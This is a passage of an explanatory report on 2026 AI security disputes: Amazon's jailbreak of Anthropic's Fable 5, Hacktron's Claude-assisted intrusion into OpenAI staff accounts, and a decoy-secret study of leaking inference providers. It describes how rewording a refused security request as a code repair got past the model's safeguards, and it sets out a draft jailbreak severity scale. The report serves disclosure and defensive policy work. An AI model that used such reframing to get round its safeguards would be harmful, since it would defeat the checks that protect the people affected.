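Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks ended on Monday 15 June with the controls still in place, according to a Wired report quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds with the White House* (2026). On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

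### What permission Amazon had and whom it told

Amazon's researchers had lawful access to Fable 5, as any customer did, but it is less clear whether they had permission to try to get past its safeguards. Amazon was one of the first 12 partners in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own software. Permission to use a model to look for bugs does not necessarily cover attacks on the model's safeguards.

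Anthropic or the government may have asked Amazon to do the testing. In *Anthropic's Mythos mess just keeps getting more complicated* (Vigliarolo, 2026), Jessica Lyons, an editor at The Register, said that Anthropic had asked Amazon to review the models before the release, but no other account confirms this. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model, but Fortune (2026) could not establish whether Amazon was responding to a White House request or acting on its own. A government request alone would not have waived Anthropic's terms.

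Anthropic does not seem to have minded the testing. In its statements of 12 and 30 June, it objected to the government's reaction, not to Amazon's research, and it later worked with Amazon to review the findings. The researchers also avoided other people's systems by testing the models on open-source code and code written for the tests.

Anthropic probably heard about the flaw before the government did. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic" and that Jassy spoke to officials afterwards. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, had written three days earlier that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. Nobody has published a date. If the researchers started after the launch, Anthropic knew about the flaw for at most two days before officials did.

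Amazon therefore began as coordinated disclosure requires but told others before giving Anthropic time to respond. That may not have been deliberate, since Jassy raised the matter on a call about another subject. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

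### What the researchers obtained

Katie Moussouris has given the most detailed public account of Amazon's report. She runs the security company Luta Security and created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. Anthropic gave her a copy of the report and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* explains that the researchers used open-source programs with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers asked it to repair the code. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

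On 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case the model had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Axios reported in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* that Amazon's concerns centred on such demonstrations, which security teams call proofs of concept, according to several people familiar with those concerns. Moussouris may be describing the same output, because a script that checks a repair often has to attempt the attack the repair should stop. Anthropic's 12 June statement had mentioned only the discovery of "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", which made the finding sound slightly milder than it was.

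Whether this was a jailbreak depends on what the safeguards were meant to block. Anthropic blocks some probably harmless requests as a precaution, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's method got the model to answer requests within the margin, but not dangerous ones. If that is right, Amazon did get past a safeguard but obtained only routine security work.

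### The case for the order

Lutnick's letter did not describe the technical problem. In the passage that Vigliarolo quotes, the government cited an "unacceptable risk" that foreign military intelligence would end up using the models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public defence of the controls a day later. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had come forward with the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He said the government had acted "reluctantly" and would lift the controls once Anthropic patched the flaw. In the part of his post that Reece (2026) quotes, he called this "a reasonable safety request".

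Other officials complained about the release itself, telling Axios in *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on computer security. According to The Decoder, the order provided for voluntary government oversight of AI models, and Anthropic released Fable 5 before the government had set up the clearinghouse that might have reviewed it. Because the oversight was voluntary, the release looks more like a breach of trust than a violation of any rule.

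Officials may also have had a reason they did not give Anthropic. Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the same method, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. The government's evidence is not known. Anthropic disputed the suggestion and said officials had never raised it.

Even without that suspicion, there is a reasonable argument for acting quickly. Anthropic had spent months telling officials that Mythos was too dangerous for the public and that strong safeguards made Fable 5 safe to release. Then one of Anthropic's largest investors, which stood to lose money if the model failed, reported that the safeguards could be bypassed. An official who could not judge the report in an afternoon might sensibly prefer a short suspension to leaving the model online when the report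 might be right.

In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi rejects the government's reading of the evidence. He concludes that there was no jailbreak, but that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down anyway. He thinks the government needs the power to demand a takedown for a good reason and deserves some deference when it claims an emergency. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wants a transparent process set out in law.

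### The case against it

Anthropic's main argument was that anyone could get the same results from other models. It found that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the vulnerabilities in the report. It also asked eight models to reproduce the report's one exploit demonstration, and all eight, including Claude Haiku 4.5, succeeded.

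These tests are good evidence that what Amazon obtained was not dangerous, but weaker evidence about what else the method could obtain. Amazon's researchers had used flaws that were already public or they had planted themselves, and many models can find such flaws. The worry was that the same request would also work on a program with a subtle flaw that only Mythos could find. To rule that out, someone would have to try the method on much harder code and compare the results with those of weaker models. Anthropic says the method exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the tests it described on 30 June covered only the flaws in Amazon's report.

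Moussouris objected that the request was defensive. Programmers need to be able to ask a model to repair a file, explain why the repair matters and write tests to confirm that it works. In her view, this is the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders, and removing it would make the model worse at fixing bugs. Kahn points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses. Both are right, so it matters a great deal whether other models offer the same help. If attackers can already get it elsewhere, blocking it in Fable 5 mostly hurts defenders.

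Moussouris had seen export rules do this kind of damage before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate controls on sensitive technology, added "intrusion software" to its list in terms so broad that they also covered reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. She served on the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for defenders. She suggested T-shirts with the researchers' request on the front and "this shirt is a munition" on the back, modeled on a 1990s protest against export controls on encryption.

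Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. By 15 June, about 100 security professionals from companies including Nvidia, Adobe and Google had signed it, and the number later reached nearly 150. The signatories accepted that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws and writing exploits but denied that the models are "uniquely good". They also warned against taking the best tools from defenders while Chinese models were improving. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report when they signed, so the letter is better evidence of how much defenders rely on these models than of what Amazon had found.

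Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not designed the powers behind it for AI systems that the public uses over the internet. Courts have also treated published computer code as protected speech in some cases.

The order did not fit the stated problem very well either. It restricted only foreigners, although Americans could also misuse a dangerous jailbreak. It also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to approved partners and with fewer safeguards, so a way round Fable 5's safeguards should have made little difference to that model.

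Earlier disputes may explain the mismatch. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 trusted organisations that would receive Mythos, then added about 50 more after officials had approved it. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's report probably triggered the order, but the government already had reasons to want one.

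Anthropic's choice of reviewer may have made things worse. An unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", although she sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Her politics don't affect whether weaker models can find the same flaws. Still, a reviewer chosen by both sides would have been more persuasive than one whom Anthropic had picked and given the report.

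### The new classifier

Anthropic and the government settled the dispute with a new classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

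Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. The 99% figure seems to contradict her first prediction, but it applies only to the technique in the report, and a different one might still work. Her second prediction was accurate, as Anthropic admits that the classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

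Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own tests. If those tests are sound, the patch does little to stop an attacker from getting the kind of help Amazon demonstrated. It may do more when flaws are harder to find, because Opus 4.8 would be more likely to miss them. The patch also means that a weaker model sometimes handles everyone else's debugging.

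### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It began drafting one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Raters score a jailbreak on four axes. The first two measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could lead to a real attack.

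| Axis | What it measures | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Expert-level results with severe consequences if misused | Results that widely available tools can match |
| Breadth | How many different attack tasks the technique works on | Many targets or kinds of attack | A single vulnerability, which scores 0 |
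| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Works on the first or second try | Needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Already public, or very easy to find | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, which scores 0 |

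Raters add up the four scores to get a provisional level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain score is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

Raters may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak produced one exceptionally dangerous result, because the vendor cannot fix it soon, or because it is worse when combined with other known jailbreaks. The rule prevents a vendor from arguing a rating down after scoring, but a vendor that rates its own product could still give low scores to begin with.

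Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had enabled a model to find the flaw that month, and no other tool could have found it, the capability gain would have been large. The jailbreak would have scored zero for breadth if it worked on no other flaw, and zero for discoverability if a trusted researcher had kept it confidential. The total might then have understated the danger, but raters could have raised the level, because Anthropic lists a new critical flaw in widely deployed software as an example of an exceptionally dangerous result.

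Now suppose someone uses the same jailbreak on a current model. Every scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the rating is CJS-0. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the other available tools have improved. The ban on lowering a level therefore applies only within one assessment, and a later assessment can produce a lower rating.

By this reasoning, Amazon's finding would probably have been rated CJS-0, since Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same. The scale therefore supports Anthropic's position in the dispute, which is a reason for others to test it. But comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is a sensible way to judge it, and Amazon is helping to draft the scale. A government that disagreed with a rating would have to dispute something specific, such as whether the researchers had tried the technique on hard enough flaws.

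On the discoverability axis, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets the lowest score and a public one gets the highest, so researchers can raise a jailbreak's severity rating by publishing it, even though the model has not changed. This makes sense as a measure of risk because more attackers can use a public technique, but it could understate the risk of a secret jailbreak that attackers have found independently. Publication doesn't affect the rating of a jailbreak with no capability gain, because scoring stops before discoverability is considered.

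A jailbreak's score can also depend on whether the raters trust the person who reported it. Pliny may have kept the score of his universal jailbreak down by withholding it in July, but only if the raters trusted him to stay quiet. A vendor that does the rating could give a Glasswing partner more credit for silence than it would give an anonymous critic, and could accuse a researcher who publishes of having made the problem worse.

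Anthropic published the scale as an early draft, asked for criticism from universities, companies, civil society and governments, and expects to revise it. It plans to use the ratings to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, it says it will start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, and it opened the HackerOne programme for hacking-related jailbreaks at the same time.

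### What changes for vendors and researchers

Vendors used to risk mainly embarrassment and the cost of a fix when someone reported a jailbreak. This report took Anthropic's newest product, Claude Fable 5, offline for almost three weeks while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic says it had 90 minutes to respond to the government, whereas OpenAI had 90 days to deal with the extraction of ChatGPT's training data before the researchers published.

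Dismissing a report as minor has therefore become riskier for a vendor, even when the vendor is right. The source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access "rather than dismissing as isolated". A vendor that takes this advice will block first and investigate afterwards. That is prudent if the flaw is serious, but otherwise users lose useful features so that the vendor can reassure officials. Security specialists told Axios that AI companies might remove abilities that defenders rely on, and Stamos said the government had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research".

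Researchers can no longer predict what a report will lead to. It is unclear whether Jassy expected his remarks to result in export controls. The controls damaged a company in which Amazon has invested at least $13 billion, and an Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that employees were joking that their company had "snitched". An outside researcher who wants a flaw fixed without colleagues around the world losing the model now has a reason to keep quiet or to describe the finding very cautiously.

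A researcher whom a vendor ignores can now try the government. Beyond the vendors, Matthew Green could take his report on encrypted reasoning only to the public. Officials could have pressed the vendors for an answer without exposing the weakness to attackers. But a competitor could also use this route to present a small flaw in a rival's model as a threat to national security. Nothing suggests that Amazon did so, and its stake in Anthropic makes it unlikely. Axios did not name the other companies that called officials or report what they said.

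Reporting a jailbreak only to Anthropic may no longer keep it from the government. The company promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, share its new safeguards for independent testing and take part in the vulnerability clearinghouse created by the executive order. Axios expects the clearinghouse to sort reports of jailbreaks and prompt injection as well. If its staff check whether weaker models can produce the same results before officials act, a report like Amazon's should be much less likely to lead to a shutdown. Until it is clear how the clearinghouse will work, a researcher who wants a report to stay with the vendor should ask who else will see the details before sending them.

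## Hacktron's entry into OpenAI's internal code

On Saturday 25 July 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a start-up that sells security testing, took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. They used one of those accounts to propose a change to OpenAI's private code, less than 72 hours after they had started looking for a way in. OpenAI fixed its part of the problem the same day and later paid them $6,500, but it pointed out that its bounty programme did not cover the website they had broken into.

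Most of the details come from *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), a post on Hacktron's blog by Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, under the online names rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob. Their company benefits if readers think the work was skilful and careful. OpenAI has said much less, but it confirmed the payment and a fix within about 14 hours, according to CNA's *Researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI's internal systems*. OpenAI also asked Hacktron to remove the link to the proposed code change, which suggests the change was real.

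### From a public forum to staff accounts

OpenAI has a public forum where people ask for help with its products. Another company, Discourse, makes the forum's software and hosts the site. Visitors can sign in with the OpenAI account they use for ChatGPT.

The researchers combined two flaws. A flaw in libheif, a widely used library for reading image files, let them take control of the forum's server by uploading a picture. The second flaw was in OpenAI's sign-in system. When someone signed in to the forum, the forum received a token, a digital pass that identifies the user. ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex accepted the same tokens, so whoever controlled the forum could enter its users' ChatGPT accounts.

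Some of those users worked at OpenAI and had connected their accounts to other services, including the one that stores the company's code. Pedhapati said in CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* that the team could have read users' private ChatGPT conversations. The researchers said they could also have reached connected email and Slack accounts.

Hacktron did much of the technical work with Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 found the image flaw but could not exploit it reliably. That night Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which produced a working attack in about three hours. Pedhapati thinks the whole job would have taken him two to three months without Claude.

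According to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI'daki güvenlik açığı, Claude ile keşfedildi*, Hacktron's researchers had a special version of Opus 4.8 for qualified security specialists. Anthropic could relax the model's refusals for them but could not authorize them to enter another company's systems. Without OpenAI's approval or a bounty that covered the work, Hacktron may have broken Anthropic's usage rules too. Anthropic declined to comment.

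### The order of events

The researchers took control of the forum between 05:00 and 06:00 UTC. Between 08:00 and 10:00, after confirming that the problem affected other OpenAI products, they reported it through OpenAI's bug bounty program. They entered the employees' accounts and proposed the code change after filing the report, between 13:30 and 15:30. They then added this evidence to their report, messaged friends at OpenAI and stopped testing. At 22:49 OpenAI replied that it had fixed the issue.

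Some press accounts have the order wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* says the researchers proposed the code change, then stopped at once and reported the flaws. By the researchers' own timeline, they had reported the problem at least three and a half hours before they touched the employees' accounts. OpenAI therefore had a chance to act before the most intrusive step, but the researchers also did not need that step to have something to report.

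The researchers gave OpenAI little time to answer. Their first report arrived between 1 a.m. and 3 a.m. on a Saturday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, and they were in the employees' accounts by early morning. Their timeline does not mention a reply from OpenAI in between.

### Why they proposed a code change

The researchers proved their access with a pull request, a proposed change that other programmers review before it becomes part of the code. They say they chose this method to confirm their access "without allowing ourselves to learn any sensitive information". Using a secret file as proof would have meant opening it, and OpenAI would have had to trust them to delete it. A pull request leaves a numbered record in OpenAI's system, where staff can check and close it.

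The choice was restrained, but the researchers still added something to an internal OpenAI system while posing as an employee. They made the request through Codex, which normally works on a copy of the code, so it probably loaded some of OpenAI's files even if the researchers read none of them.

Outsiders cannot verify Hacktron's claim that its researchers looked at nothing else. OpenAI can check its own records. It carried out an internal security review, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Rai summarises in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*. OpenAI's published comments do not dispute Hacktron's version of events. Rai and Cumhuriyet both write that the researchers used a single employee's account, whereas Hacktron writes that they compromised several. Both may be right if the researchers gained access to several accounts but acted from only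 one.

### Whether they needed real employees' accounts

The researchers could have proved the sign-in flaw with their own accounts. One of them could have signed in to the forum, taken his own token from the server they controlled and used it to open his own ChatGPT account. He could also have connected that account to a private code repository of his own to show that an attacker could get from the forum to a user's code.

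That test would not have shown that OpenAI's employees had exposed the company's internal code in the same way. But the researchers already had good reason to think so because, according to Cumhuriyet, they had seen that some of the tokens belonged to staff. OpenAI could have checked what those employees had connected. The researchers could also have asked one of their friends at the company to volunteer an account.

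Breaking into the forum was harder to avoid, because the tokens were on the live forum and the researchers probably could not have confirmed the sign-in flaw from outside. They could have demonstrated the image flaw on their own server, since anyone can install Discourse's software. But if they had reported only that flaw, Discourse would have fixed it, and the sign-in flaw might have remained for the next person who found a way into the forum.

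### What OpenAI's rules allowed

When it paid the bounty, OpenAI said that its programme "explicitly excluded" testing against the forum and that the award recognised "the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse". It is fairly clear from this comment and the bounty rules whether each step was permitted.

| Step | Position under OpenAI's bounty |
|---|---|
| Taking control of the forum | Out of scope, according to OpenAI |
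| Finding that forum tokens also opened ChatGPT accounts | Eligible for payment as a flaw on OpenAI's side |
| Entering employees' accounts | Forbidden unless OpenAI authorised it |
| Proposing a change to internal code | Forbidden if it involved accessing, modifying or using confidential OpenAI data |

The available copy of the rules is undated, and OpenAI may have changed them before July. In it, OpenAI tells researchers to "interact only with your own accounts" unless it authorises them to do more, and makes no exception for harmless demonstrations of a flaw. The rule on other people's data also required the team to stop by the time it sent its first report, and arguably as soon as it found other users' tokens.

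The report and the payment went through OpenAI's bounty programme, but much of the testing fell outside its rules, so the researchers could not count on its safe harbour. Rai and Tom's Hardware are therefore only partly right to describe the work as part of the programme.

Even with OpenAI's permission, the researchers would have needed Discourse's, because the forum was on Discourse's servers. Discourse accepts reports about its software through its own HackerOne programme, but that is different from allowing someone to break into a customer's live site. Without Discourse's permission, the researchers risked liability under the CFAA.

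### The argument for proof by access

Vendors find a security report harder to dismiss when it includes a demonstration. Matthew Green's warning about encrypted reasoning had little effect until another team showed the vendors real passwords. Similarly, a report that someone could take over a help forum might seem minor, especially if the forum is out of scope, but it is much harder to postpone a response when the report comes with a pull request in the company's main code repository.

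OpenAI's rules let it adjust a flaw's priority and reward based on its likelihood and impact, so researchers have a financial reason to demonstrate the worst result they can reach. A vendor that wants researchers to stop early could promise to assess the full impact itself and pay accordingly.

By proving the whole chain rather than one flaw, Hacktron also showed the public that a small team could reach OpenAI's internal code. Pedhapati said his team was only "three people" with Claude and Codex subscriptions, and did not think it was as capable as Chinese attackers. CBS News points out that a hostile state could probably get in as well, perhaps faster, and might try to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Hacktron did not claim to have reached any weights, but its access to internal code makes that worry more concrete.

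### The argument against it

Each further step affects people who did not agree to take part. For some hours, three strangers could have entered the ChatGPT accounts of forum users who had signed in to ask for help. The researchers also used an employee's account and acted in that person's name. OpenAI's security staff had to treat the event as a real intrusion until they established what the researchers had done, because a criminal who was caught might also claim to be doing research.

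The speed of the fix is also weak evidence that the extra step was necessary, because OpenAI already had the first report and might have fixed such a serious problem that day anyway. Nobody can tell whether the pull request, the messages to friends or the original report prompted the fix.

CBS News reports that Hacktron's team wanted to help OpenAI and then gain access to one of its more capable security models, which have fewer restrictions. "We are the good guys," Pedhapati said. Wanting publicity or better tools gives a firm a reason to prefer the more dramatic proof, though it does not make the research dishonest. Hacktron's media coverage page, *メディア*, includes an article headlined "Did Hacktron’s OpenAI probe go too far?"

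On balance, the researchers went further than they needed to when they entered an employee's account. Testing with their own accounts and listing the staff tokens they had found would have given OpenAI nearly everything it needed. They could then have asked for permission to continue, as Carlini and colleagues did before extracting a layer of OpenAI's models. Entering the employee's account would have been easier to justify if OpenAI had rejected the report or ignored it for weeks.

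### Fixes, payment and a partnership

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, thanked the researchers and said the company had "narrowed the permissions on Community sign-in tokens" and revoked the affected tokens and sessions. Someone who took over the forum, even through a different flaw in its software, should no longer be able to use its users' tokens to get into ChatGPT.

Hacktron also reported the image flaw to Discourse on 25 July. Discourse replied on Sunday, had a fix ready on Monday and published a security notice on Tuesday. It also began processing images in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage from any future image flaws. Hacktron's post is dated 13 September, nearly seven weeks after the notice.

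OpenAI paid the $6,500 bounty on 1 September. That was the top of the usual range in the undated rules, but OpenAI had raised its maximum reward to $100,000 the year before, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025). Access to staff accounts and internal code sounds worth far more. OpenAI's comment on scope may explain the difference, because it was paying only for the sign-in flaw. A much larger payment could have encouraged others to ignore the scope.

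Hacktron gained more from its later partnership with OpenAI, under which it looks for vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems, with priority given to connections with third-party services. Zhang writes in *Partnering with OpenAI* that the researchers will also get broader access to OpenAI's models through Daybreak Red. They will then have both the model access they had wanted and permission for the kind of testing that was out of scope in July.

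The partnership makes sense for OpenAI, since attackers do not respect a bounty's scope and Hacktron had found a serious weakness just outside it. But other firms may conclude that breaking the rules can win a contract if the result is impressive enough. OpenAI has also made ordinary bounty work more attractive. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in November the company raised its rewards for exceptional critical flaws to nearly $172,000 and planned a security sprint with outside researchers.

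### How an intrusion differs from a jailbreak

OpenAI could fix the flaw behind this intrusion by defining exactly what a forum token should give access to and rejecting every other use. Engineers usually cannot fix a jailbreak this way, because blocking one prompt may leave many similar ones working.

Jailbreaks and intrusions also call for different kinds of proof. A jailbreaker only has to show that the model gives the forbidden answer, usually in the jailbreaker's own account. An intruder can nearly always go further, from a server to an account and then to whatever that account can open. Each step may expose more people, so security rules need to specify where researchers should stop.

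The legal risks also differ. Jailbreaking a model from one's own account may be only a breach of contract. Taking over the same forum and entering the same accounts to steal code or read private conversations would clearly have been a crime. Until Hacktron sent its first report, OpenAI could hardly have distinguished the researchers from an attacker with those aims by their actions on the server.

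The developers of libheif had changed the faulty code the previous year, but the version on OpenAI's forum did not include the change. Discourse updated the sites it hosts, but people who run its software on their own servers have to rebuild their installations. Hacktron has traced libheif to products from Slack, Meta and GitHub, among others, and CNA reports that Hacktron is continuing similar tests at other companies. OpenAI's authorisation does not cover those tests.

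## HD Moore's unannounced test of AI intermediaries

HD Moore also tested companies without asking them first, but he never entered their systems. Moore is chief research officer at the security company Dragos and created Metasploit, a well-known tool for testing whether computers can be broken into. From July to November 2026, he and his team sent commercial AI services about two million prompts containing fake passwords, keys and private links, then watched to see whether anyone used them. They found that attackers had broken into at least three AI providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them.

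### What the intermediaries do and promise

An intermediary such as OpenRouter gives developers access to hundreds of models through a single API. It passes each request to an inference provider, a company that runs the model on its servers. Several providers may offer the same model, and intermediaries often choose the cheapest. That provider may pass the request on to another company. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, every company that handles the request can read the whole prompt and the answer.

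Many providers offer Zero Data Retention (ZDR), a promise not to routinely store prompts and answers after processing them. OpenRouter customers can limit their requests to endpoints that qualify (an endpoint is a provider's entry point for one model). But customers can't easily check the promise, because they get the same answer whether or not someone keeps a copy.

### How a decoy identifies a leak

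Each prompt carried a one-time link, a fake login and a working key to an empty account at Amazon's cloud service, AWS, according to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*. Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, also lists references to private code repositories. Moore's team used each decoy in only one prompt to one provider, and controlled the servers and accounts that the decoys led to. hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, describes using similar decoys on his own servers: when a thief tries a decoy key on AWS, the key's owner gets an alert. Moore's team could then look up which prompt had contained the key and which provider they had sent it to.

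A single alert showed that someone on that route had read the prompt, but the provider might have forwarded the request, so the alert did not necessarily show which company was responsible. The researchers therefore mapped about 2,000 routes. They studied error messages that contained other companies' error messages and watched which computers downloaded images linked in the prompts. Hundreds of the routes included a system they could not identify.

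The team counted any attempt to use a decoy secret as a sign of exposure. In Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, Moore says such an attempt meant "someone, somewhere in the AI ecosystem had seen the original prompt". Each secret existed only in its own prompt, so nobody could have found it elsewhere or used it by chance. This was the main protection against false alarms.

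This reasoning is stronger for keys than for links. Nobody logs in to a stranger's AWS account by accident, but software may open a link automatically to fetch a page or check it for malware. Dragos recorded some large US providers fetching links again after the first request. To tell whether a link had leaked, the researchers also had to consider when and from where it was opened, and whether the same thing happened on other routes.

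The method also misses anyone who reads a prompt without using the secrets in it. A company that kept prompts to train a model would not set off an alert, so Moore's results give a minimum number of leaks and do not clear the other providers.

### Break-ins, resellers and ignored privacy settings

Moore (2026) published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, without naming the companies. The earliest of the three break-ins dated to mid-July, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*. In the worst case, attackers copied every request the team sent to one provider during several short periods and took about 200 AWS keys in the second half of October. They tried some of the keys within hours and then made tens of thousands of requests with them. They also looked through cloud storage and tried to give themselves more access. The accounts were empty, but Dragos concluded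 that the attackers had almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too.

In the other two break-ins, some of the stolen requests had specified zero data retention (ZDR). That does not prove that the providers stored them, because an intruder on a server can copy a prompt while the model is processing it, even if the provider keeps its promise not to store it.

Moore found a different problem in a marketplace where the seller with the lowest bid handles each request. Sellers could read and keep customers' prompts by turning on logging. The sellers he traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, and they tried the fake logins one after another on his test servers. Dragos did not name the marketplace or connect it with OpenRouter.

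Some providers also appeared to ignore their customers' privacy settings. Systems at one Chinese AI company extracted links from more than half of the prompts the team sent to its models, and from about two-thirds of those marked for zero data retention or no data collection. *Geheimnisse, die KI anvertraut wurden, von Unbekannten ausgenutzt* reports that someone in China opened one link 24 days after the team sent it, and that several devices then opened it too.

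### Which companies were involved

Several providers published their own accounts after Moore's report. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* summarises four of them. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, issued a statement on 24 November.

| Company | What it said had happened | What it did or advised |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a credential on GitHub, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts from June and July | Advised affected users to replace any secrets in their prompts |
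| Phala | An attacker took over a server handling OpenRouter requests on 21–22 October, possibly until 8 November | Gave the same advice |
| Novita | A routing mistake sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax itself between 28 May and 11 November | Gave the same advice |
| Atlas Cloud | Links in prompts were opened after it had forwarded them to MiniMax | Stopped forwarding requests and told users to treat their secrets as exposed |
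| MiniMax | Its security system stored links from forwarded prompts and opened some of them | Switched the system off for those requests and deleted the links |

Together AI and Phala both admitted that outsiders had obtained data, so Moore is not the only source of evidence that prompts leaked. Phala's dates also match the worst break-in, but Dragos did not name that provider. Novita described a routing error rather than a break-in. If Phala and Together AI are two of the three breached providers, the third has not been identified.

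On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. It said it had notified all potentially affected customers and found no breach of its own systems. ENTER.CO identifies the removed providers as Together AI, Phala and Novita, but Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says neither OpenRouter nor Dragos had named them. OpenRouter still had not named them by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), so ENTER.CO may have inferred the names from the companies that had come forward.

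Moore later told Reuters that MiniMax was the Chinese company in his report. In The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*, which carries the Reuters findings, he says that links his team sent through various providers were repeatedly opened from Singapore two to three days later. This happened only when a request reached MiniMax's own cloud, not when other companies ran MiniMax's models, which is good evidence that MiniMax's systems were responsible. MiniMax has since confirmed that its systems opened links, including some from requests marked for zero data retention (ZDR).

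MiniMax says it was checking for security threats and did not keep full conversations. It says it found no sign, in the requests it examined, that prompts or answers had reached outsiders. A security check could explain the visits from Singapore, although it would be more useful if done immediately. It doesn't explain why one link appeared weeks later in a channel on Feishu, a workplace chat service, where devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. An employee might have shared a suspicious link with colleagues, but ENTER.CO's *La IA china MiniMax abrió enlaces privados enviados en prompts* notes that MiniMax's statement does not address the chat.

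The other allegations are weaker. Researchers saw unusual activity from the Moscow region involving links sent to MiniMax, but could not establish that anyone there had opened them. Someone also tried to download private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, but Moore did not know who it was or whether they had obtained any code.

MiniMax may not be solely responsible for the ignored privacy settings. A customer who chose Novita had no reason to expect MiniMax to receive the prompt, and MiniMax may never have received the customer's request for ZDR. Root.cz, summarising a report by Ars Technica, also names Atlas Cloud, StreamLake and OpenRouter as routes through which data reached MiniMax. It calls MiniMax the harmful provider in two of the three cases of misuse, whereas the anoni.net article treats the company's link collection separately from the break-ins. Storing links against customers'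 wishes is a serious failure, but it differs from stealing their passwords.

### Why Moore could not warn the companies

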